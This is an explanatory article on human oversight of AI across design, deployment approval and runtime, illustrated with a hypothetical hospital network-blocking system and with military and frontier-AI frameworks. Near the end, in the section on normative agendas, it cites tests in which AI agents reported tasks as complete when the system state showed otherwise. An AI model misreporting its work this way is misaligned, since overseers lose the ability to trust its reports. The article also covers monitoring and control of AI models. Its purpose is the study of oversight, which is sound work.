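# Human oversight of AI at design time, at deployment and at runtime

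## What human oversight is and when it can act

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. It matters most where an error can injure someone or cause irreversible damage, as in medicine, defence or critical infrastructure. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Researchers studied how people supervise automatic systems in aviation and nuclear power for decades before today's AI.

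Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to someone and train them to do. In their account, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. They also warn that oversight can appear to exist but fail when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so.

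What overseers can do depends heavily on when they act. An engineer who writes a rule before the system exists has no record of its behaviour. A manager who approves the finished product has test results. Someone who monitors the system in use sees the actual cases but sometimes has only seconds to respond. Much of the disagreement about oversight arises because authors have different stages in mind.

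### Design time, the deployment gate and runtime

Design time is when people set a system's purpose, assumptions, limits and decision rules. The deployment gate is a decision to approve, restrict or refuse the system's use, based on evidence gathered beforehand. Runtime is when the system is in use and producing decisions.

The word "deployment" can mean either the decision to put a system into use, which has a date, or the period of use that follows, which may last for years. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the first meaning in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) when it recommends public evaluation and approval "before deployment". Baum and Laux (2026) use the second in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* when they write of a system's "operational deployment". "The hospital oversaw the deployment"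 could therefore describe one committee meeting or three years of daily supervision. Calling the decision the "deployment gate" and the period "runtime" avoids this ambiguity.

### An intrusion-blocking system in a hospital

A hypothetical hospital has a network that carries patient records, office traffic and data from connected medical devices such as infusion pumps. Each day, an AI system judges 1,000 network sessions (continuous exchanges between two machines) that look suspicious, and blocks those it classes as hostile. Of these sessions, 50 are actually hostile and 950 are harmless. Blocking a harmless session can cut off a medical device, and missing a hostile one lets an intruder in. The sessions arrive about 86 seconds apart if spread evenly over 24 hours.

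The provider and the deployer share the decisions. The provider, here a security company, develops and supplies the system. The deployer, here the hospital, uses it under its own authority.

At design time, the provider's engineers choose the data the system learns from and the kinds of attack it should recognise. Their written assumptions about attackers, methods and targets are the system's threat model. The hospital's security staff and clinical engineers then decide how confident the system must be before it blocks a session, and whether it may cut off a device on a ward. Lowering the confidence threshold will generally catch more of the 50 hostile sessions but also interrupt more of the 950 harmless ones, so somebody has to weigh the harm from missed attacks against the harm from interrupted sessions.

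Before deployment, the hospital's leadership reads the test results. It can then approve the system for the whole network, approve it with restrictions (for instance, on the office network only), or refuse it.

Once the system is running, it blocks or allows each session by itself. A security analyst on duty can cancel a block that is about to take effect, lift one already in force, or block a session the system let through. A nurse who sees a pump lose its connection can telephone the analyst but cannot restore the connection. The head of security reads the logs at longer intervals and can change the threshold or ask the leadership to suspend the system.

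This division of labour closely matches a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, in which an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist overrides individual wrong outputs. A clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many patients, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report to the vendor. No one could do all of this alone, because the radiologist doesn't see the trend across patients, and the committee doesn't see the scans or the trend until someone reports to it.

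### Gates and switches

People who write about oversight often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but the metaphor is vague. Computer scientists have used "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux replace the metaphor with a causal test of whether the decision would have gone ahead without that person.

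A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default, that is, when nobody outside the process steps in, but the person can prevent, modify or override that decision or change the process itself. An approval requirement is a gate and puts the person in the loop, while a veto window, in which the system acts unless someone objects in time, is a switch and puts the person on the loop.

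The difference is easy to miss on the older scales that rank systems by how much authority the machine has. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role differs in kind between these two levels, although they are only one step apart on the scale.

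If every block needed the hospital analyst's approval, the system would block nothing while she was away from her desk, and the hostile sessions would continue. Under the veto arrangement, every block takes effect in her absence, including the wrong ones that cut off medical devices. By choosing between a gate and a switch, the hospital also chooses which of these errors will occur when nobody is watching.

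(The two uses of "gate" are unfortunate. Baum and Laux's gate stands in front of each single decision, perhaps dozens of times a day, whereas the deployment gate is one decision about the whole system.)

Applying the causal test requires first specifying a process, as Baum and Laux illustrate with a self-driving car. If the car needs confirmation before it changes lane, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route round a traffic jam and the driver may overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Similarly, the hospital's leadership is in the loop for the decision to adopt the blocking system, which requires its approval, but takes no part in decisions about individual sessions.

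Placing a person in or on the loop does not guarantee that the person does any good. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and who is in a position to substantially reduce its risks by doing so. An employee who must click "approve" on every output and does so without looking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is always on the loop, because a person whose input the process needs to run is, in that capacity, part of the process. The same employee may hold both roles, which is sometimes unavoidable but creates conflicts of interest and weakens critical distance. Their main remedy is to put a structurally independent overseer at a higher level.

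They add a second dimension, the source of the person's judgement. In what they call complementary intelligence, the human could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. In hybrid intelligence, the judgement depends on the machine's way of representing the case. Their example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has adopted the system's representation of a deteriorating patient. The clinician can still override any alert, but has lost the independence that made the second opinion worth having. A security analyst who learned what an attack looks like mainly from the blocking system's decisions would be in the same position.

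### Live, delayed and advance correction

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight by when a person on the loop can act. In synchronous oversight, someone monitors operations in real time and can intervene at once, as the analyst does when she cancels a pending block. In asynchronous oversight, someone reviews past operations, say in a weekly audit, and corrects how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets constraints and authorisations in advance so that certain decisions can never occur.

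Review is synchronous, rather than asynchronous, if the reviewer can still stop a decision before it has any effect, however long the review takes. For example, review is synchronous when an office releases a batch of decisions only after a reviewer has gone through them. A network block is a less clear case because its effect continues for as long as the block lasts. An analyst who lifts a block after ten minutes has corrected that decision, but the pump was still offline for those ten minutes. Of the three modes, only the synchronous one can change the outcome of a particular decision, while the other two act on the process that produces decisions.

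Anticipatory oversight closely resembles design, but Baum and Laux distinguish it by several conditions that must occur together. The constraint applies to a live decision process while the provider's system is in operation, and it concerns a specific context of use. Most importantly, people can inspect how the system behaves and then revise the constraint. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is only design. The security company's choice of a model architecture would normally count as design, while the hospital's confidence threshold for ward devices counts as anticipatory oversight, provided that someone does revisit it. If the hospital sets the threshold once and never reads the logs, calling it anticipatory oversight becomes hard to defend.

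All of this depends on whose runtime is meant. The provider's runtime lasts from the system's first deployment until its decommissioning. The deployer's runtime is the time in which the system processes inputs in that deployer's own setting, and it is one phase of a smaller cycle. Suppose the security company already has its product running at other sites when the hospital buys it, so the following steps all take place during the provider's runtime. The hospital spends a month setting thresholds and permissions, which is the deployer's design time. Deployer runtime begins when the hospital switches the system on. At the end of the quarter, the head of security reviews the logs, a phase Baum and Laux call inspection time. The head of security finds that the system has cut off too many pumps and raises the threshold for ward devices, which returns the hospital to design time.

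So the phrase "at design time" needs to specify whose design time it is. Delayed and advance correction also fit into this nesting. The quarterly review takes place outside the hospital's runtime but within the provider's runtime, and its findings shape the hospital's next round of design decisions.

### Which of these activities count as oversight

Baum and Laux limit their taxonomy to involvement at runtime, in a broad sense that includes the deployer's whole cycle. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, has a similar emphasis. In it, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, "typically at runtime". One of the seminar's working groups said that training, design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, although oversight cannot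 be effective without them. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg told the seminar that many kinds of human involvement serve the same aims, some during operation and some at inspection, and that design decisions support them. She reads the AI Act's concept of oversight as narrower, because the oversight it requires must take place while the system is in use.

Gaube and colleagues also define oversight in terms of a system's use, but they divide it into layers that go beyond real-time monitoring. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers work on aggregate data over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order a retraining.

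The EDPS takes a broader view of timing. It accepts that oversight can occur at different stages of a system's life, including before deployment, and it counts regular auditing among the steps that follow a decision. It concentrates on real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. However, the EDPS does not always use "oversight" this broadly. Its conclusion recommends approval before deployment as a complement to human oversight, which suggests that the two are separate.

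Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, while the others use one word for both. They draw on research on company boards, which defines control as the capacity to initiate, constrain or terminate action, and oversight as watching over what others do without doing it oneself. For AI, control covers operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or happens afterwards, and its purpose is to detect and remedy failures and create incentives against future ones. By these definitions, the hospital's confidence threshold is control and the quarterly log review is oversight.

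Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control becomes less clear when they apply it. They class red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as oversight, although it happens before the system is released. They also recognise "active" oversight, in which people monitor a system live and step in, which is hard to reconcile with a definition built on governance and hindsight. They answer that this kind of oversight prevents a failure only by triggering a control. Whether something counts as oversight also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example of an automated production line with human quality inspectors, one can describe the inspectors as overseeing the machinery from outside or as part of a single system with humans in the loop. They leave that choice to management and ask that it be documented, since it can affect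 how people run the line.

The camps disagree less than their terms suggest. Manheim and Homewood list the human in the loop among the means of control and warn that a person who merely approves predetermined outputs provides "a veneer of human oversight". Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion through an argument about causation. The disagreement is mainly about whether work done before use counts as oversight. If a hospital's leadership studied the test results carefully but assigned nobody to watch the system, the hospital has overseen it once on the broad usage, but not if oversight means supervision during use. The broad usage does no harm as long as the time is always named, as in "oversight at the deployment gate" or "oversight at runtime", and it lets us compare what people can learn at each stage.

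### Before, during and after

Manheim and Homewood take their sense of timing from a framework that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum published in 2021 for autonomous weapons. It crosses three periods (before, during and after deployment) with three layers. The technical layer is the machine itself, the socio-technical layer consists of the people who work with it, and the governance layer contains the institutions to which those people answer. Applied to the hospital, the nine cells look like this:

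| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The leadership settles who must answer for the system, and to whom | No mechanism found | A review body demands an account and can impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Staff learn the system's limits and set its thresholds | The analyst supervises and intervenes | Staff examine past blocks and explain them |
| Technical | Goals and rules go into the software | Feedback compares the output with the goals | Logs allow people to reconstruct each decision |

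In Manheim and Homewood's basic definition, control occupies the four cells where the two lower rows meet the first two columns, while oversight occupies the governance row and the "after" column. A weapon's deployment usually lasts for a short, definite period, but a blocking system may run for years. For a system that runs continuously, Manheim and Homewood suggest that "after" should mean looking back at its past actions, even while it is still working.

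The framework's most informative result is its empty cell, which represents institutional oversight of a weapon during its use. Verdiesen and her co-authors found institutional supervision before deployment and institutional review afterward, but no process for institutional oversight during use in the literature they searched. They argue that this gap also weakens the later review, because no independent body can confirm what happened during use. The gap may last only hours in a short mission, but in the hospital it could last from the day of approval to the first formal review. During that time, the analyst would handle sessions one at a time, and the leadership that accepted the threat model would hear nothing about whether it still holds.

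## Oversight at design time

Before the hospital's blocking system assesses its first session, people decide its purpose, what kinds of attacker to plan for and what it may do about them. They have more time at this stage than at deployment or runtime, but less evidence.

| Design decision | In the hospital | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep intruders out without interrupting patient care | Hospital leadership |
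| Threat model | Intruders come from outside, use stolen passwords or infected attachments, and copy patient records | Provider, with the hospital's security staff |
| Classification criteria | The features of a session that count as signs of an attack, such as its destination, timing and volume | Provider |
| Alarm threshold | How confident the system must be before it blocks | Hospital |
| Operating limits | The hospital's own network, and only the device types in the provider's tests | Provider and hospital |
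| Permitted actions | Block a session, but never switch off a machine or delete a file | Hospital |
| Conditions for stopping or asking | After blocking five ward devices within ten minutes, block no more on the wards and call the analyst | Hospital |

The threat model shapes the classification criteria. When a system learns from examples, its engineers collect and label recordings of hostile and harmless sessions, and training produces the criteria by finding features that separate the two. If the threat model assumes that intruders come from outside, the engineers will collect few recordings of employees misusing their own accounts, and the system will probably miss such misuse. Criteria can also be too broad, as in 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft that fitted its criteria for an enemy missile.

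### Operating limits and the duty to stop or ask

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, sets well-known operating limits. It requires sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before it continues. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that the geographic limit was new, since the original directive had limited only the duration. He also noted that measures that once had to "ensure" the result now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it, which is a weaker requirement. A further update was pending in mid-2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous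 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Ending an engagement is often the cautious choice for a weapon. A system that blocks intruders on a hospital network has no equally safe way to stop, because intruders can get in once it stops blocking. Its designers therefore have to specify what happens after it stops, including which part of the network the stop rule covers, whom the system alerts, and what it does if nobody answers.

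Someone or something must also notice when the system has crossed a limit. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, say that validating such limits is very challenging and an open research question. They suggest a safety margin around the conditions that designers expect, and a warning when the system nears the edge of its approved conditions, but concede that this edge could be hard to detect. In the hospital, a program can easily check a device's address and type, but it is much harder to check whether the device's traffic still resembles the traffic in the tests. After a software update, a pump keeps its name and address but may send data in a pattern that the tests never included.

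Larwood and colleagues also propose a way to find failures between people and machines before the system is built. Analysts draw the steps by which the person and the machine each observe, orient, decide and act. They mark every point where information passes between the two and ask how that exchange could go wrong. Larwood and colleagues invent the example of a tool that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If a controller cannot understand a recommendation in time, she may learn to ignore the tool, or she may follow the recommendation without understanding it. The analysts then work backwards to possible causes, such as data near the operating limits or a recommendation that changes with every small change in input. For the hospital, this would mean asking what its analyst sees on her screen when a block is pending, and whether she can tell from it that the device is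 an infusion pump.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The system scores each session from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sessions that look more like attacks, and blocks any session whose score reaches the threshold. Suppose the tests suggest these results for a day's 50 hostile and 950 harmless sessions:

| Threshold | Hostile sessions blocked | Hostile sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked |
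|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 2 | 285 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches five more hostile sessions and interrupts 76 more harmless ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on *r*, the harm of one missed attack divided by the harm of one wrong block. The day's total harm, measured in wrong blocks, is 10*r* + 19 at a threshold of 0.9, 5*r* + 95 at 0.7, and 2*r* + 285 at 0.5. So 0.7 is better than 0.9 when 5*r* exceeds 76, that is, when a missed attack is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrong block. Lowering the threshold further to 0.5 is better only if a missed attack is more than about 63 times as bad.

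An engineer who minimised the number of errors would choose 0.9, which gives 29 errors, compared with 100 and 287 for the other two options. That calculation sets *r* to 1, so it treats a missed intruder and an interrupted print job as equally bad, though perhaps nobody at the hospital agreed to that.

Test data cannot show how much worse a missed attack is than a wrong block, because that ratio is a judgement about harm. The provider doesn't know what happens on a ward when a pump loses its connection. The security staff are responsible for missed attacks and may prefer a low threshold, while the clinical engineers are responsible for working devices and may prefer a high one. The hospital's leadership is responsible for both kinds of harm, so it should set the ratio after hearing from both groups and from the nurses. The staff can then turn the ratio into a threshold. If the leadership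 judges a missed attack to be ten times as bad as a wrong block, the staff set the threshold at 0.9, and the system makes 59 blocks a day, 19 of them wrong. The staff could also set a higher threshold for ward devices, where a wrong block does more harm.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes a similar argument about weapons in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He argues that the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians must be set in advance and reflect doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability, and that individual operators under time pressure cannot strike it consistently. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro writes about governments and non-profits and calls such trade-offs policy choices that require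 democratic accountability.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers use the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, to ask when people who act mainly through earlier choices still have control. As Kozlovski explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), the main response to those weapons was to keep a person in or on the loop. That alone guarantees little when a system acts far faster than people can. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a philosophical account of what more is needed. It sets out two necessary conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates as design requirements for AI systems.

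The first condition, tracking, is that the human-AI system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently when the reason is different. Suppose one of the hospital's pumps is delivering a drug to a patient while an identical pump sits connected in a storeroom. Blocking the first pump could hurt the patient, which is a reason to require more confidence before doing it. If the system applies the same threshold to both pumps, it does not track that reason. Engineers could change this by connecting the system to the record of which pumps are in use.

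The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. This can fail even when everyone has worked carefully. Perhaps the engineer who set the threshold understood the scores but did not know that ward pumps were on the network, while the clinical engineer understood the pumps but thought the system only sent warnings. Neither could have foreseen that a lower threshold might interrupt a patient's treatment. Tracing would succeed if one of them learned what the other knew. That person may be a designer, since *Human-controllable AI* (2025) allows the relevant moral judgements to be made during either design or operation.

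Tracking does not specify which reasons, or whose, the system should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how close they are to the action. A self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian and merges perfectly tracks the reasons closest to each manoeuvre, but it may still fail to respond to its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the reasons must really count in favour of an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. If the head of security wanted a low threshold only to avoid bad publicity, a system that responded to that wish would not be under meaningful control in Veluwenkamp's sense.

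### A normative agenda for AI agents

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the distinction between near and distant reasons to work out what Baum and Laux's anticipatory mode requires of people. They study AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In their main example, the head of a research group puts an agent in charge of her correspondence, and it handles dozens of items an hour. She would gain little by delegating if she had to approve each action, but she could miss what mattered to her if she only reviewed totals from time to time.

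Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Something similar could happen at the hospital if the older machines on a dialysis ward send irregular data. Each block would look reasonable, but one group of patients would bear most of the interruptions.

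A human assistant learns the group leader's priorities through training and conversation, and she can ask him whether he understands why students matter. Baum and colleagues argue that she can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so she has to state her broader reasons beforehand. They call the result a normative agenda. It contains the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide it where the rules give no clear answer, and the triggers that make it hand a case to a human. At the hospital, a boundary might be that the system may not switch off machines. A consideration might be that interrupting treatment is worse than interrupting office work, and a trigger might be the fifth blocked ward device in ten minutes.

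The agenda doesn't have to be complete, and the authors think it never could be. A new fact can override a reason that holds by default. For example, the group leader may let the agent refuse unsolicited requests from journalists, but then an old collaborator who also writes for a newspaper sends one. The principal, the person who delegates the task, therefore refines the agenda in a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, she writes or revises it, perhaps after trying a draft in simulation. In the action phase, which the authors call runtime, the agent works under it. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with the agenda, looking for expectations she never wrote down, conflicts between her reasons, and grounds on which other people might object. She can make small revisions within a working session, but a change in her role or institution calls for a broader rewrite.

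For this cycle to work, the technology must represent reasons together with their exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and put revisions into effect before the next inspection. A system that produced a million machine-readable justifications would fail the second requirement even if they were all correct.

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which the cycle can fail, and the dialysis ward can illustrate all of them:

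- In a specification failure, the hospital never writes down that dialysis machines need special protection.
- In a translation failure, the hospital writes it down, but the product allows only one threshold for all devices and so cannot represent the instruction.
- In a compliance failure, the product accepts the instruction, but the running system blocks the machines anyway.
- In an inspection failure, the logs show the blocked machines for months and nobody reads them.

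The hospital would be responsible for the specification failure and usually for the inspection failure, and the provider would be responsible for the other two. If the provider's logs were unreadable, the provider would also be responsible for the inspection failure.

Harm can also occur when nobody is at fault. The paper argues that the principal still owes the people affected an explanation, because she could have taken precautions earlier, but that she does not necessarily deserve blame. It calls this strict moral answerability. The analysis covers only a single human principal, and the paper says that extending it to institutions would take further work. Applying it to a hospital is therefore a stretch, particularly in deciding who answers for what.

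They also acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can create an illusion of control, in which the documents satisfy a regulator without changing what the system does. They doubt that current agents meet their three requirements, citing tests by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete although the state of the system showed otherwise. They conclude that if a high-risk agent cannot meet the requirements, people should postpone its deployment.

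### Santoro's case for putting design first

Baum and colleagues want advance and live oversight to complement each other. Santoro puts more weight on design, at least where decisions are fast, lethal and irreversible. His Modern War Institute article gives the example of a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look for further cues, such as how the van moves, when it appears and what it passes. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, and the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, Santoro considers the soldier's power to override the system a poor basis for a decision about life and death.

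Critics reply that combat is too varied for any dataset to cover. Santoro answers that if a model trained on extensive operational data cannot handle a novel situation, there is no reason to expect one soldier under extreme time pressure to do better. He thinks rules settled calmly in advance matter most in these moments.

Santoro makes a parallel case about policing. If a dispatch system sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, he would correct the training data, the proxies for risk and the objectives. Officers who override individual dispatches treat only the symptom, and may cause problems in other neighbourhoods. Accountability should also be traced back to the design. In the military case, an engineer who ignored a known fault would bear a different responsibility from one who worked in good faith, just as military justice already distinguishes negligence from honest mistakes.

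US policy is compatible with this view. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every use of force. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

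Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, a condition he states himself. In that case, an operator who overrides the system is only interpreting the same data more slowly and with more fatigue. The hospital doesn't meet this condition, because the analyst can telephone the ward and learn that a patient is attached to the pump. She also has more time than a soldier, since 59 blocks a day is about one every 24 minutes. Reliable overrides are therefore a realistic aim at the hospital, which weakens the case for relying mainly on design there.

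His answer about novelty is less convincing. A soldier who doesn't recognise a situation may know that he doesn't and hold fire, whereas a model can assign a high confidence score to something unlike anything in its training data. Consistency is also a drawback when the rule is wrong, because every copy of the system makes the same mistake.

### Limits that rest on the designers' assumptions

Limits written in advance depend on the designers' assumptions, which may not hold in conditions they did not foresee. In war, the other side tries to create such conditions. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission on military AI, describes intelligent and adaptive opponents who look for vulnerabilities in every type of engagement. The US directive tells designers to expect "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but they can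 prepare only for countermeasures they have already seen or can imagine. The commission favours early design work but wants legal and ethical compliance to continue throughout the system's life.

The hospital's threshold depends on such assumptions. The staff chose 0.9 because a missed attack was ten times as bad as a wrong block and 50 of the 1,000 daily sessions were hostile. If 100 become hostile and the system still catches the same share of them at each threshold, lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch ten more hostile sessions but add 72 wrong blocks. That is worthwhile whenever a missed attack is more than about seven times as bad as a wrong block. At the leadership's ratio of ten, 0.7 is now the better setting, even though neither the hospital's values nor the software has changed.

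A new method of attack can do more damage than a larger number of familiar attacks. Suppose intruders begin to enter through the connection a pump manufacturer uses for remote maintenance, which the threat model treated as trustworthy. The classification criteria would give their sessions low scores, so the system would block none of them. The rule for stopping or asking is supposed to back up the criteria, but it would not help here because it counts blocked devices and therefore depends on the same assumption.

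Santoro thinks that human work continues after design. In his Modern War Institute article, he calls design and monitoring complementary, and he asks operators to watch for patterns of engagement that drift from what the designers expected and for outputs that suggest a malfunction. In his article on public services, he wants managers to monitor results so that they catch unintended consequences early. But he also proposes asking after every failure why the designers did not anticipate it, and some failures will be impossible for anyone to anticipate.

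The monitoring he describes for weapons mainly covers the system's own behaviour, which would not be enough at the hospital. While intruders used the maintenance connection, the system could keep making its usual 59 blocks a day, with the usual mix of right and wrong ones. An operator who watched only for unusual system behaviour would notice nothing wrong. To discover the change, someone would also have to track what attackers are doing.

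## Deployment gates: how a system is approved for use

By the time the hospital's leaders meet to decide on the blocking system, changing its design would be slow and costly. They have to judge whether the provider's test results justify running it on a network with patients' devices attached.

### The parts of a gate

A deployment gate has six parts, though organisations often leave some of them unstated.

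| Part | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the hospital's own network, at an alarm threshold of 0.9, the system stops most intruders and rarely interrupts harmless traffic |
| Evidence | The provider's tests, in which the system blocked 40 of 50 hostile sessions and 19 of 950 harmless ones |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 40 hostile sessions blocked a day, and at most 20 harmless ones |
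| Authority | The leadership, after hearing the security staff and the clinical engineers |
| Outcome | Approve, restrict or refuse |
| Conditions | Only the device types in the tests, and no software update without notice |

The claim has to name a place, a setting and a use, because nobody can test whether a system is safe in general. The evidence then has to be strong enough to support the claim. Suppose the provider tested the system on a single day's sessions and it blocked 40 of 50 hostile ones. That exactly meets the criterion, but the result could partly be luck. If the sessions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the system's average is about 33 to 44 out of 50. With 20 days of sessions and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 39 to 41.

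The leadership therefore needs a rule for doubtful results. If it approves the system unless the tests reveal a problem, a small test favours the provider, because small tests reveal few problems. A small test counts against approval if the leadership approves the system only when the tests establish the claim.

Whoever decides on approval must also be free to refuse it. A head of security who has already bought the system and promised it to the wards will find it hard to refuse, even if they understand the test results as well as anyone.

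Restricting the system's use narrows the claim that needs support, so weaker evidence may be enough. If the leadership approves it for the office network only, nobody has to provide evidence about infusion pumps. Conditions on the approval keep the running system close to the one that was tested. If the staff later lower the alarm threshold to 0.5, the system will block about 285 harmless sessions a day, a rate the leadership never approved.

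### One-off, staged and expiring approval

A one-off approval lasts until somebody withdraws it. It takes little effort and gives staff a stable system to work with, but it requires the leadership to look at the evidence only once.

In a staged release, the leadership approves the system one step at a time. The hospital might first let the system record what it would have blocked without blocking anything, then switch it on for the office network, and finally extend it to the wards. Each stage provides evidence for deciding whether to approve the next. This delays full deployment, and the system stops no hostile sessions during the recording stage. Early results can also mislead, because a good month on the office network is weak evidence of how the system will handle pumps on the wards.

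OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Users encountered failures that had not appeared in the evaluations before deployment. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a process that now has three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In research, where OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Later stages give the model wider access, so safety depends more on the model's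 own behavior.

If approval expires, the system shuts down unless the leadership renews it, whereas one-off approval lets it keep running by default. An expiry date prevents the system from running on unreviewed because a committee forgot about it, but if the renewal were missed, the hospital would lose its defence against intruders. The hospital would need a fallback, such as letting the system block only with the analyst's consent until the leadership has met.

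A fixed review date is a weaker arrangement. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to check at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. If OpenAI missed a review date, it would break the commitment, but the model would presumably stay in service.

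### The commander's decision

An autonomous weapon passes through at least two gates before it is used. The state approves the type of weapon after a legal review, and a commander later decides whether to use it in a particular operation.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that debates about human control often overlook the commander's role. A commander can confine the weapon to a defined area, certain categories of military objective, or a limited period. These constraints reduce the risk to civilians and keep the weapon in conditions where it performs well. The article concludes that setting these limits can have more effect than a last-minute intervention by an operator, who may be tired, overloaded or too slow.

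This is plausible where a constraint entirely removes the opportunity for an error. If the commander has confined the weapon to an area of open sea, the operator doesn't need to recognise a civilian bus on a screen. Few constraints do this in a city, so the commander depends much more on knowing how the weapon fails. According to the article, commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb, but they do need to understand the risks of the particular system.

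### Frontier developers' frameworks

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, cannot test a model for one use in one place, as the hospital can, because customers will use it for almost anything. They instead assess whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe, and base its safeguards on the answer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared call for tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. The policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

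OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The current version has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards each model needs.

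In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's gate therefore requires judging both what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. The capability levels are defined fairly concretely, but the standard for safeguards, "sufficiently minimised", leaves far more to the discretion of the people deciding.

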